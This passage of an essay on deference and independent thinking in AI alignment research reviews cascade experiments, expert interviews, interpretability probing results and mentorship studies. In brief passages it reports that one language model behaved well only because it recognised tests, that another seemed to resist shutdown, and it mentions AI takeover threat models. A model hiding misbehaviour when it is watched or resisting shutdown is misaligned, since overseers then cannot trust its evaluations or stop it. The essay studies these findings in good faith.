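As in Cara's cascade, a long run of identical public guesses contained at most two people's worth of private evidence. A signal that is right 67% of the time gives odds of 2:1, so two of them give 4:1. A strong signal gives 6:1, so when it conflicts with the run, it has roughly a 6/(6 + 4) = 60% chance of being right (a little more or less in practice, since one answer was slightly more likely from the start). But someone who counts four matching guesses as four separate pieces of evidence gets odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16:1 in favor of the crowd's answer and chooses it.

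The watchers divided almost equally into people who learned well from others, conformists who followed too much, and dissenters who followed too little. March and Ziegelmeyer then changed what the watchers could see to find out what caused the mistakes.

| What the watchers saw | Conformists | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's private signals | 14% | 32% |
| Guesses by computers known to reason correctly | 44% | 16% |
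| Guesses by other people | 34% | 49% |

Watchers conformed most often when they knew that the guessers reasoned well. Doubts about other people's reasoning kept some watchers from wrongly following the crowd, but led others to ignore it when they shouldn't have. Newcomers to alignment tend to think the people ahead of them are very clever, so their situation is closer to the middle row than the bottom one.

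If these results carry over, the advice to think independently often reaches the wrong people. A newcomer who has read about AI risk for a month has only weak evidence of her own and may already be giving it too much weight. An experienced researcher whose experiments count against a popular agenda has strong evidence, but she is the person most likely to discard it because everyone she respects disagrees. Telling everybody to defer less would help her and the conformists, but it would make the dissenters' judgments worse.

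### How a group loses what its members keep

Even people who give advice too little weight can reduce the independent information available to a group. Suppose 100 researchers each estimate some quantity, with unrelated errors that are typically about one unit in size. They then all hear the same senior researcher's estimate, which is no more accurate than any one of theirs, and move part of the way towards it. If each gives it a weight of w, one researcher's typical error becomes √((1 − w)² + w²), and the typical error of the group's average becomes √((1 − w)²/100 + w²).

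| Weight on the senior researcher | Typical error of one researcher | Typical error of the group's average | Independent researchers who would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.31 | about 11 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 4 |

When each researcher gives the senior researcher's estimate a weight of 30%, she defers too little to maximize her own accuracy, which would be higher at 50%. But the error in the group's average is already three times what it would be if no one had deferred. Individual errors cancel out in a large group, but the senior researcher's error is now in everyone's estimate and can't cancel. Even if the senior researcher's typical error is half that of the others, a weight of 30% raises the group's error from 0.10 to 0.17.

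The damage comes from everyone consulting the same person. If each of the 100 researchers consults a different colleague, so that everyone is consulted once, each researcher's error still falls to 0.76, but the group's average estimate doesn't change. A newcomer who wants to get good advice and be useful to the field could therefore look for a mentor her friends aren't already quoting, or write down her own estimate before she asks.

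So Nanda and Shah needn't disagree with the psychologists, because deferring more could make most individuals more accurate while reducing what the field as a whole knows.

### From puzzles to alignment

An experimenter can tell when someone gives advice too little weight, because the experimenter knows the right answer and how accurate the adviser was. Nobody knows how accurate a senior researcher is about AI catastrophe. One could ask newcomers for an estimate, show them the senior researcher's, and see how much they revise their own. But even if they moved 90% of the way toward the researcher's estimate, it would be hard to say whether that was too far.

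The social setting in these studies also differs from that in alignment research. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that most of the "advice" in them wasn't offered to help anyone. Participants usually just saw a stranger's number, whereas a research lead can explain her reasons, answer questions and decide whether to renew a contract. Zonca and colleagues deliberately removed trust and social pressure from their experiment, so it can't measure the fear of losing a community that Hyvärinen described. These differences probably make people defer more in alignment than in a laboratory. The type of question may have the same effect, since Bailey and colleagues found that, when the adviser was described neutrally, people gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions than on those with a definite answer.

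Feedback may not teach people how much to defer. Participants in Zonca's study got feedback after every trial and still used advice badly. In Ziegelmeyer's large experiment, though, where people faced very many situations, the bias nearly disappeared. Alignment researchers get so little feedback on what would prevent a catastrophe that they have little chance to learn whose judgment deserves weight.

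Figures like 2:1 or 27% are therefore a poor guide to how newcomers behave. The tendency to count copied opinions as separate evidence seems more likely to appear in alignment too. People showed it in a simple game where they knew the rules and could in principle have worked out who was copying. In alignment, it's much harder to find out where a colleague got an opinion.

### What experts say when asked for their own views

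If alignment researchers mostly copied one another, we would expect senior people to agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, which McLean conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and what would prevent one. He told them to answer from their own models rather than defer, as far as possible. They disagreed with the standard views more often than he had expected.

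| View | Experts who leaned towards it | Experts who leaned against it |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will be roughly a scaled-up language model | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could well take over | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| New regulation would help to prevent a catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |

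The rows don't add up to 17 because the interviews were loosely structured and many people never discussed a given point, so a person not counted in a row didn't necessarily disagree.

Some of the dissent was fundamental. Alex Turner argued that the usual takeover story assumes that AI systems will misread requests like a literal-minded genie, whereas language models usually understand what people mean. He thought an AI might still take over because a person told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and worried more about AI locking in extreme inequality, which she put at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that can't follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover.

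People who backed the same research also had very different levels of confidence in it. Evan Hubinger found it hard to imagine success without reverse-engineering neural networks, unless people got lucky. Nanda, who works on reverse-engineering them, called it "big if true". A contributor who deferred to Hubinger would join the same kind of project as one who deferred to Nanda, but the two would react quite differently to a year of disappointing results.

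McLean's methods probably made disagreement look more common than it is. He chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions. He also asked for independent impressions, formed without deference, which tend to differ more than the all-things-considered views people act on. On the other hand, nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the influential organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, was available. Several interviewees criticised it, so its members would presumably have added to the disagreement. The interviews give a newcomer who says "the experts think" good reason to ask which experts, but they don't show how common each view is. They are also nearly three years old, and opinions about language models in particular may have changed.

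The experts disagreed about deference too. When McLean asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, the most common answers included a lack of independent thought, insularity, and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. But a handful of interviewees objected to his whole project because they thought people in the field already spent too much time on theories of how their work would help. Ngo said he mostly tries not to make up such theories, because understanding things helps in ways nobody can predict.

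Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, said in an interview that many people had until recently expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because that was the exciting breakthrough of the time. They now expected it to resemble a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake again. When a whole field changes its mind at once, its members may all be responding sensibly to the same news, or a few may have responded and the rest copied them, and a survey of their opinions would look the same either way.

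### The people who never joined

McLean acknowledges that all his interviewees were at least somewhat convinced that AI could be an existential risk. Such agreement among alignment researchers is questionable evidence that the danger is real, because people who found the arguments weak mostly chose other work.

Suppose 1,000 capable people study the case for AI catastrophe. If it's sound, 600 of them find it convincing, and if it's flawed, 200 do. One in ten of the convinced joins the field, and nobody else does. The field then has either 60 members or 20, but all of them find the case convincing either way, so polling them can't show whether it's sound. We would need to know how many of the original 1,000 were convinced, and surveys of the field leave most of those 1,000 out.

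Some sceptics do join, perhaps because they like the work. Suppose one in 50 of the unconvinced does. If the case is sound, 60 of the field's 68 members believe it, or 88%. If it's flawed, 20 of 36 do, or 56%. Learning that a randomly chosen member is convinced now favours the sound case by 88 to 56, or about 1.6:1. For a randomly chosen reader, the ratio would be 600 to 200, or 3:1. Agreement inside the field is some evidence that the case is sound, but much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had looked into it.

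If Nanda had gone into quantitative finance, as he nearly did, his doubts would have disappeared from the field along with him.

It would help to ask people who didn't choose their career because of AI risk. McLean cites an AI Impacts survey in which 2,704 machine-learning researchers gave a median chance of 5% that human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction. These researchers are a useful comparison, but not a neutral one. Many have probably never examined the arguments closely, and people who think a technology is likely to kill everyone may be less inclined to build it, so the profession could underrepresent people who are worried about AI risk.

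Selection most affects the beliefs that lead people to join the field. A person can join without any opinion on whether probes work, so field-wide agreement about probes would be less suspect than agreement that AI is dangerous. But selection also happens within each team, because people who think probes are useless seldom apply to a team that builds them, and members who come to think so often leave. A newcomer who asks her colleagues whether the agenda is promising will therefore hear mostly from people who were already inclined to say yes. She could also ask people who turned down the job or used to have it, though they have been selected too and may want to believe they chose correctly.

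## Who notices when a research agenda has stopped making sense

If people who doubt an agenda tend to leave it, those who stay may be slow to notice when it stops making sense. Having their own model of AI risk should help, because a researcher who has only adopted someone else's conclusion can't tell which new evidence should change it. Alignment researchers have dropped or cut back several agendas in recent years, and a few of them have described how it happened.

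A research agenda can fail at its stated goal, as when a monitor built to detect lies misses most of them. An experiment will reveal that failure. An agenda can also succeed but stop mattering for AI risk, for example because AI companies have moved to systems that the monitor can't read. To notice that, someone has to think about how the monitor was going to prevent a catastrophe.

### A method with no answer key

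When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means much to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to rewrite the whole list as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a very large dictionary:

activations ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …,

where nearly all the a's are zero. One common way to train it is to minimize

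reconstruction error + λ × (number of a's that aren't zero),

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could name.

Nanda now runs a team at Google DeepMind that worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. In a progress update, the team said its two main goals were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to do more basic science on them. If the method could turn any activation into something readable, many other problems in interpretability would become far easier.

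Nobody knows which features a language model really has, so the researchers had nothing to check their dictionary against. They measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations from a given number of features, and found designs that did better. Nobody could say how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team called this a significant mistake. In the six months after the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* drew attention to the method, the team had learned little about whether the larger hope was realistic.

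### The test of March 2025

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda and Shah, reported a different kind of test. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, which people would want done even if they had never heard of interpretability. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into helping.

The team compared a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with a sparse probe, which uses only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit coincidences in its training examples.

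They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous sentence in capital letters. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
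|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Couldn't fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the activations | About 0.05 lower than on the activations |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the probe needed. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap between a single feature and the linear probe.

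The comparison was unfair to the autoencoders in one respect. The researchers had used them to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have identified those examples by their question marks. They then cleaned up the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. A reader also objected that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept people have already defined, whereas an autoencoder is meant to find the concepts the model uses, which might be slightly different. Smith and colleagues had become unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe.

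They found the result disheartening but wouldn't have changed direction because of it alone. Other researchers had reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on further probing tasks, on making models forget things and on steering their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the autoencoders even on tasks where they had first looked promising.

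Several failures together can be persuasive when one isn't. Suppose a method that will transform interpretability beats simple methods on half of all tasks, and an ordinary method does so on a tenth. One failure is then 1.8 times as likely if the method is ordinary (0.9 against 0.5), and four independent failures are about 10 times as likely (1.8⁴). These four weren't fully independent, though, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote Kantamneni and colleagues' paper.

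### Who had doubts first

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels did their experiments as trainees under Nanda in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They had really wanted the autoencoders to win. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they were repeatedly misled by promising results, and the autoencoders' advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare against. They could find this out without a view about AI catastrophe, because what they needed was knowledge of what a fair comparison looks like, which is part of a domain model, and a supervisor who was glad to have the answer.

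More experienced people had been sceptical earlier. The Google DeepMind team thanks Shah for reaching many of its new conclusions well before it did, and names nine others who had made similar points, including Shlegeris. Most of them worked outside the team. The thanks are for views on the team's whole change of approach, so all ten may not have predicted how well autoencoders would perform.

Sam Marks of Anthropic, one of the nine, commented on the March results that he had thought for some time that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and partial understanding should already be useful. He therefore treated autoencoders as a fancy way of sorting activations into groups, and the bad news changed his mind only a little. But he thought people who had seen them as a step towards a complete and accurate account of a model should probably change their minds a lot.

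Marks's comment is good evidence for the second reason. The same experiment meant different things to people with different theories of change, so a contributor who didn't know her team's theory couldn't have worked out how worried to be.

### What the experiments left open

The team later gave up its larger aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had gone from seeing a low chance that the work would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium big deal. He had once thought researchers might understand everything important in a model, but he now saw no realistic way to understand one well enough to rule out deception.

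The case against trying to reverse-engineer models completely depends partly on beliefs about AI risk. A probe's score doesn't show whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, because that depends on what might be happening in the other 10%. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five. Someone confident that AGI was 50 years away could accept all the experimental results and still work on complete reverse-engineering.

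Autoencoders have had mixed results on safety problems closer to the ones the team cares about. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its existing alignment tests, largely because the model could tell it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness by adjusting the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best adjustment came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from an autoencoder. Nanda (2025) used this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing research on concrete tasks. But when Anthropic had teams of researchers compete to find a goal hidden in a model, a team with an autoencoder won easily.

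So the method is still used as one tool among several, mostly to find things nobody thought to look for. The argument in 2026 is more about how to judge interpretability work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that when researchers judge it against simple methods that never look inside a model, work survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding.

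In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision*, Ngo repeated his doubts about theories of change and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to identify one in advance. Shah replied that many people think they can substantially reduce AI risk without first deeply understanding intelligence. Both had access to the same experimental results, so more experiments of this kind probably wouldn't settle their disagreement.

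### A programme that ran out of time

In the same discussion, Ngo said that interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of how agents reason) were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work on agent foundations but has since shifted most of its attention away from technical research.

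MIRI's retreat began with a newer programme, which it started in 2017. Developers have little idea how an ordinarily trained network works, so MIRI set out to find another way of building powerful systems that would be transparent from the start. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would offer a way to approach all the basic problems of alignment.

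Soares wanted the research to make people less confused, so they could think about alignment without accidentally talking nonsense. He acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument. MIRI also kept most of the results private, so outsiders couldn't test them the way Kantamneni and Engels tested autoencoders.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

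A view of AI risk helps researchers notice when an agenda has stopped making sense. Suppose a programme is making steady progress and needs another 20 years. Its researchers should be pleased if AGI is 40 years away, but they should probably stop if it is ten years away, even though nothing has gone wrong in the research. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

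Soares and Yudkowsky, the senior staff who doubted the programme, were two of the three people whose ideas had started it. Some of the staff left, while others stayed to try to rescue the work. The published account covers only the senior staff's growing pessimism, so an outsider can't tell whether a junior engineer had reached the same conclusion earlier.

By the start of 2024, MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. One person at MIRI added a dissenting note to the announcement of this change, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent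 disaster.

The older work did not necessarily fail, since research can be good and still not be finished when it's needed. A MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves, later said that the agent foundations team had seemed a "slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agents.

### Theorems that held up

Alex Turner's doctoral work went well by ordinary academic standards. He studied why AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and two of his papers earned spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also worked on impact measures, the kind of penalty Bob wanted to study instead of robustness. One of his methods penalized a system for changing its own ability to pursue a randomly chosen goal, and it produced cautious behaviour in fairly complicated simulations.

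In 2022, at the end of his PhD, Turner called this method pointless for aligning AGI and wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. The theorems were still true and the simulations still worked, but he had come to think they didn't help much with the problem he cared about.

Turner could have asked himself about this three years earlier. In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan suggested that he try to put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He went back to proving theorems, which felt good and had clear boundaries. He also took a lot on trust. When a high-status person's comment confused him, he assumed he was misreading it.

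Turner changed his mind in the spring of 2022, after another researcher, Quintin Pope, asked him why neuroscientists don't stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. They could in principle do so, and evolution can't have prepared them for that option. Turner came to think that the answer might show how to give an AI system stable values. He estimated about a 5% chance that this was a fairly direct route to solving alignment.

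Turner's opinion of the older approaches then fell, although Pope's idea contained no particular objection to them. Turner suspects that he had been clinging to the belief that they could work, and that he felt safe admitting his doubts only once he had something else to hope for. If he's right, he had much of what he needed to lower his opinion of them well before 2022 but avoided using it.

Some readers were less hard on him. One researcher, who had also moved on from impact measures, thought the work on power-seeking was useful, partly because a formal paper helps convince machine-learning researchers that alignment is difficult. Another pointed out that when a paper confuses a student early in a PhD, the mistake is usually the student's.

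Of the three stories, Turner's is still the clearest case for having one's own model, because no experiment would have shown him that his theorems were irrelevant. But he didn't act on the right advice when he got it in 2019, and he had almost finished his studies by the time he noticed the problem.

### Baselines, freedom and sunk costs

Baselines, the simple methods that researchers compare new ones against, explain much of the autoencoder case. The Google DeepMind team doubts it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence without testing on concrete tasks. Anyone, whatever they believed about extinction, might have saved the team months by insisting on such tests in early 2024. Baselines don't explain the other two cases, because nobody has a quick experiment to show how much less confused people are, or whether a true theorem will matter in ten years.

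It also helped that the people in charge were free to stop. Nanda's team says it has a lot of autonomy at Google, and MIRI's leaders chose their own programme. Changing course can still put funding at risk. In 2024, MIRI didn't know how many funders of its alignment research would also pay for its public campaigning. But its leaders could make the decision, whereas a contributor who saw the same problem could only argue for a change or leave. This makes leaders look more perceptive than they may be, because an agenda ends when its lead gives up on it, even if someone else had doubts first.

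Sunk costs, however, make an agenda harder to give up, and having one's own model doesn't protect anyone from them. A model may even make the problem worse, because someone who built a detailed case for an agenda has more to defend than someone who joined on a friend's advice. The people at MIRI who expected their programme to last had some of the most elaborate models of AI risk in the field. Still, Soares and Yudkowsky gave up their main project after about three years with nothing ready to replace it, which Turner apparently couldn't do. MIRI partly credits the pandemic, when its researchers moved to quieter places and lived and worked in groups. They found that they tested ideas faster and changed direction more often.

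The DeepMind team thinks researchers more often stick with an unproductive idea too long than drop it too soon. It tries to get good evidence about whether a new direction is promising within the first two weeks. If an exploratory project has produced nothing testable when its time is up, the team advises extending it at most once, and talking to someone outside the project before deciding. A newcomer could follow this routine without her own model of AI risk, as long as someone has chosen a worthwhile test.

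Sometimes deferring would have been quicker. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that seemed to resist being shut down. He thought the danger might be real, but his manager always thought the case was boring. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told the model that being shut down mattered more than finishing its task, the resistance disappeared. The manager was right, but without the check Nanda would have had only his manager's word for it.

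### The cases nobody wrote up

Someone chose to publish each of these accounts, and publishing is easier for people with secure jobs and an audience. Suppose 10 senior researchers and 40 junior ones notice that their agendas no longer make sense, and eight of the senior researchers and two of the junior ones write about it. Anyone reading the published accounts would conclude that 80% of the people who notice are senior, when the true share is 20%.

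Researchers rarely publish failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that few papers had reported that autoencoders didn't help with practical tasks, and that the successful papers it lists each studied a single example in detail. A newcomer reading that literature in 2024 would have had good reason to think the method was working well.

The credit given to early doubters is also hard to interpret. Any large agenda has critics, and when an agenda fails, its former supporters remember the critics who were right. People who wrongly predicted that an agenda would fail are more easily forgotten. Testing whether people with their own models notice problems sooner would require recording their doubts about many agendas in advance and then counting the false alarms.

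Some of these researchers may have stopped too early. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind the programme he abandoned. Smith and colleagues said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in autoencoders from a fixable one, and that they might return to the method if its main problems eased.

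## Whether independent newcomers bring new ideas

A researcher who sees that her agenda no longer makes sense still needs a better one. People who urge newcomers to build their own models of AI risk hope that some of those newcomers will find one. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tested this hope with Refine, an incubator meant to produce researchers with their own new approaches.

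### Why Refine avoided ordinary mentors

Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, gave his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that no existing approach was a full solution, and that scientists have usually solved very confusing problems by having many people attack them in different ways. He wanted more conceptual researchers, who work on what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it, because he believed most of the field's variety comes from them.

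Almost every way into that work went through an established researcher. Shimi argued that newcomers who learn the field from a mentor also pick up the mentor's way of dividing up the problem, and then find it hard to explore a very different one. He described MATS as an "accelerated PhD" that produces more researchers for existing agendas. He thought a popular introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, was strongly influenced by Ngo's assumptions. People who started alone avoided these influences but got almost no feedback.

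If Shimi was right, apprenticeship has a drawback that Nanda's advice leaves out. A newcomer who spends a year learning to predict her mentor's decisions may become a good researcher who struggles to see what her mentor misses.

### Five people and three months

Shimi looked for people who were curious about subjects that alignment researchers seldom discuss and who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good startup founders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, paid for the programme. Five people took part from August to October 2022, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

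They spent the first two weeks reading and arguing about the history and philosophy of science and how it applies to alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant proposed ideas and discussed each idea's assumptions and weak points with Shimi. If an idea had no clear way forward, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, trying to criticise whatever the participants brought him without recruiting them to his own agenda.

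One participant, Chin Ze Shen, had been an engineer in the oil and gas industry. Engineers there list the ways a process can fail, estimate how likely each one is, and add safeguards. After only a week at Refine, he wrote that this habit might have kept him from understanding the alignment problem, because he had kept looking for specific failures he could picture. He may have been right, but the habit might also have been worth keeping at Refine, which was an incubator for unusual approaches. He didn't drop it altogether, since he also wrote a post, under the name zeshen, about treating AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem.

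### None out of five

Shimi reviewed the programme a few weeks after it ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), and scored it 0/5 against his original target. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping other people enter and do the work), and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

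By other measures, Refine did well. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep model of the problem by the end. He noted, however, that some participants had worked in alignment before the programme and that other researchers gave negative feedback.

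People can have their own model of AI risk without having a new idea, but those who advise forming an inside view tend to treat the two as the same. Someone who works carefully through the case for AI risk may well reach conclusions similar to those of other careful people, especially if she started from the same reading.

Shimi blamed much of the result on how he had recruited. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he could not have expected a linguist or a sociologist to apply. He also thought he should have put more weight on whether applicants could generate their own ideas, correct their mistakes and cope with the emotional and financial strain of independent research. He wished he had started with a tour of the whole field and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment, because he spent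 much of his mentoring translating ideas into a form relevant to the problem.

Five people are too few to show that the method doesn't work. If one participant in ten would have produced a radically new agenda, a group of five would still have produced none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even with a success rate of 45%, about one group in 20 would have no successes. One in ten might be an excellent rate, since Shimi could name only a handful of people in the whole field who had produced such an agenda. Refine also had no comparison group, and a few weeks is very little time to judge a research agenda.

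### Why there was no second cohort

Shimi decided against another round partly because pursuing its goal properly would have taken more effort, and partly because he had come to doubt the goal. Training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to whoever comes next. He thought that could make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas himself. But he led a team at Conjecture that was studying the question directly, and he believed most other people who ran training programmes were better at it than he was.

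He also thought that MATS was doing a great job and was open to some of Refine's ideas. He gave its organisers his material on how messy scientific progress usually is, hoping it would offset some of the mentors' influence. But he didn't expect MATS to replace Refine in recruiting people from very different backgrounds. He saw some chance that PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, would do so, although it too had struggled to attract social scientists.

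MATS has never tried to maximise originality. One of its organisers said in 2023 that good original work comes from combining broad knowledge, deep technical skill and careful thinking about how to investigate a problem. MATS ran workshops on research strategy and planned others on originality, though its trainees still worked mainly with a mentor. A participant in its 2021–22 pilot round remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds.

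Some people doubt that alignment needs many more approaches. A critic of Shimi's argument thought the best number was five to seven, or even fewer, because the field has so little time and money. He expected existing approaches to cover most of the problem if researchers developed them properly and used them together. He also thought AI developers were more likely to adopt an approach that already had momentum. This is reasonable unless the existing approaches share a mistaken assumption. Someone who learned the field from a leader of one of those approaches may find it hard to notice such a mistake.

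### What the five did next

Leake, one of the five, went on to lead an organisation built around her own agenda, which she announced in *Orthogonal*. Orthogonal aims to write down a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if a system pursued it, and then to design an AI that takes such a goal and acts on it. The leading candidate for the goal is Leake's proposal, QACI, and few other people were working on anything like it. Her proposed solution was new, but she placed it within agent foundations, the area MIRI had pioneered, and wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's existing model of AI risk.

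Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus, a research organisation announced in October 2023. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to study how neural networks develop during training. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the agenda. Gietelink Oldenziel therefore helped widen the range of ideas in alignment by taking the much easier route of joining someone else's unusual programme rather than inventing his own.

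The others did different kinds of work. Bricman worked on Hashmarks, a way of testing AI systems on dangerous knowledge without publishing the correct answers. In 2024 Linsefors was recruiting project leaders for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in teams, and Chin compiled a directory of AI safety communities. Shimi's prediction that most of the five would make relevant contributions looks better than 0/5 would suggest. Nobody can say how much of this work was due to Refine, since two of the participants already knew the field well.

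### Students who leave their mentors' topics

Alignment is too young and too small for good statistics about careers, but records in older sciences go back decades. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and students who published between 1960 and 2017 in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors whose records matched on 11 measures, such as citations and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They then looked at students who had graduated before the prize was awarded, when its prestige could not yet have helped them.

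Students of the future winners were about 2.1 times as likely to win a prize, after adjustment for other differences. They were also more likely to pioneer their own topics. For roughly the first ten years after graduating they did worse than the comparison group, with 28 citations a year against 37, but then they overtook it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the students had learned things their mentors couldn't easily write down, such as how to choose a problem. This is research taste, and on this account people learn it from a mentor and then use it to work on topics the mentor didn't.

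Students also did better if they studied topics unlike their mentor's and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. The size of the second effect is unclear. Going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5 according to the text, but by about 3 according to the regression table. If a scientist wrote a quarter of her papers with her mentor instead of half, which is a more realistic change, her odds of a prize would be roughly 1.5 times as high on the first figure and twice as high on the second.

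Computer scientists show a similar pattern. Those who stopped publishing with their doctoral adviser almost immediately after graduating later received more citations than those who stopped gradually over about five years or continued for at least ten. Those who continued longest tended to have more successful advisers, so better advisers can't explain why the ones who stopped early were cited more.

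### Evidence for staying close

Other results favour staying close to an adviser's research, at least at first. Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 American biomedical scientists in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's were consistently better funded early in their careers, apparently because the adviser had passed on more unwritten know-how.

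Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, looked at 18,856 life scientists who each had a doctoral mentor and a postdoctoral one. They counted a scientist as staying in academic research if he or she later trained at least one person, and 60% never did. Scientists were more likely to stay if their work resembled their mentors' work, and also if their two mentors had very different expertise. Liénard and colleagues conclude that it helps to learn from two mentors with different expertise and combine what they teach.

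That strategy may be risky. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined the careers of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby fields. Scientists who had mentors with diverse knowledge were more likely both to end up with many students and to end up with none. A cautious newcomer might avoid that risk, but a field that mainly needs a few very good ideas might benefit if some newcomers took it.

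The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure success at different times. Researchers whose work overlaps with a mentor's are more likely to get a first grant or a lasting job, while those whose work is further from a mentor's are more likely to win prizes, which mostly come later, to people who already have a grant and a lasting job. A newcomer could follow both patterns by learning one person's approach thoroughly and then moving away from it. But if the benefit of moving away takes ten years to appear, as it did for the students of future prizewinners, people in alignment who expect AGI sooner have less reason to count on it.

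### Able people or independent people

None of these studies shows that moving away from a mentor makes anyone more original. Ma and colleagues matched the mentors carefully, but the students chose how far to move away from them, and more capable students may be more willing to do so.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are exceptionally able. Each able student has a 30% chance of making an important discovery, and each of the others has a 5% chance, whether or not they leave their mentor's topic. But 80% of the able students leave it, compared with 30% of the rest.

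| | Left the mentor's topic | Stayed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally able students | 160, with 48 discoveries | 40, with 12 discoveries |
| Other students | 240, with 12 discoveries | 560, with 28 discoveries |
| Share who made a discovery | 15% | 7% |

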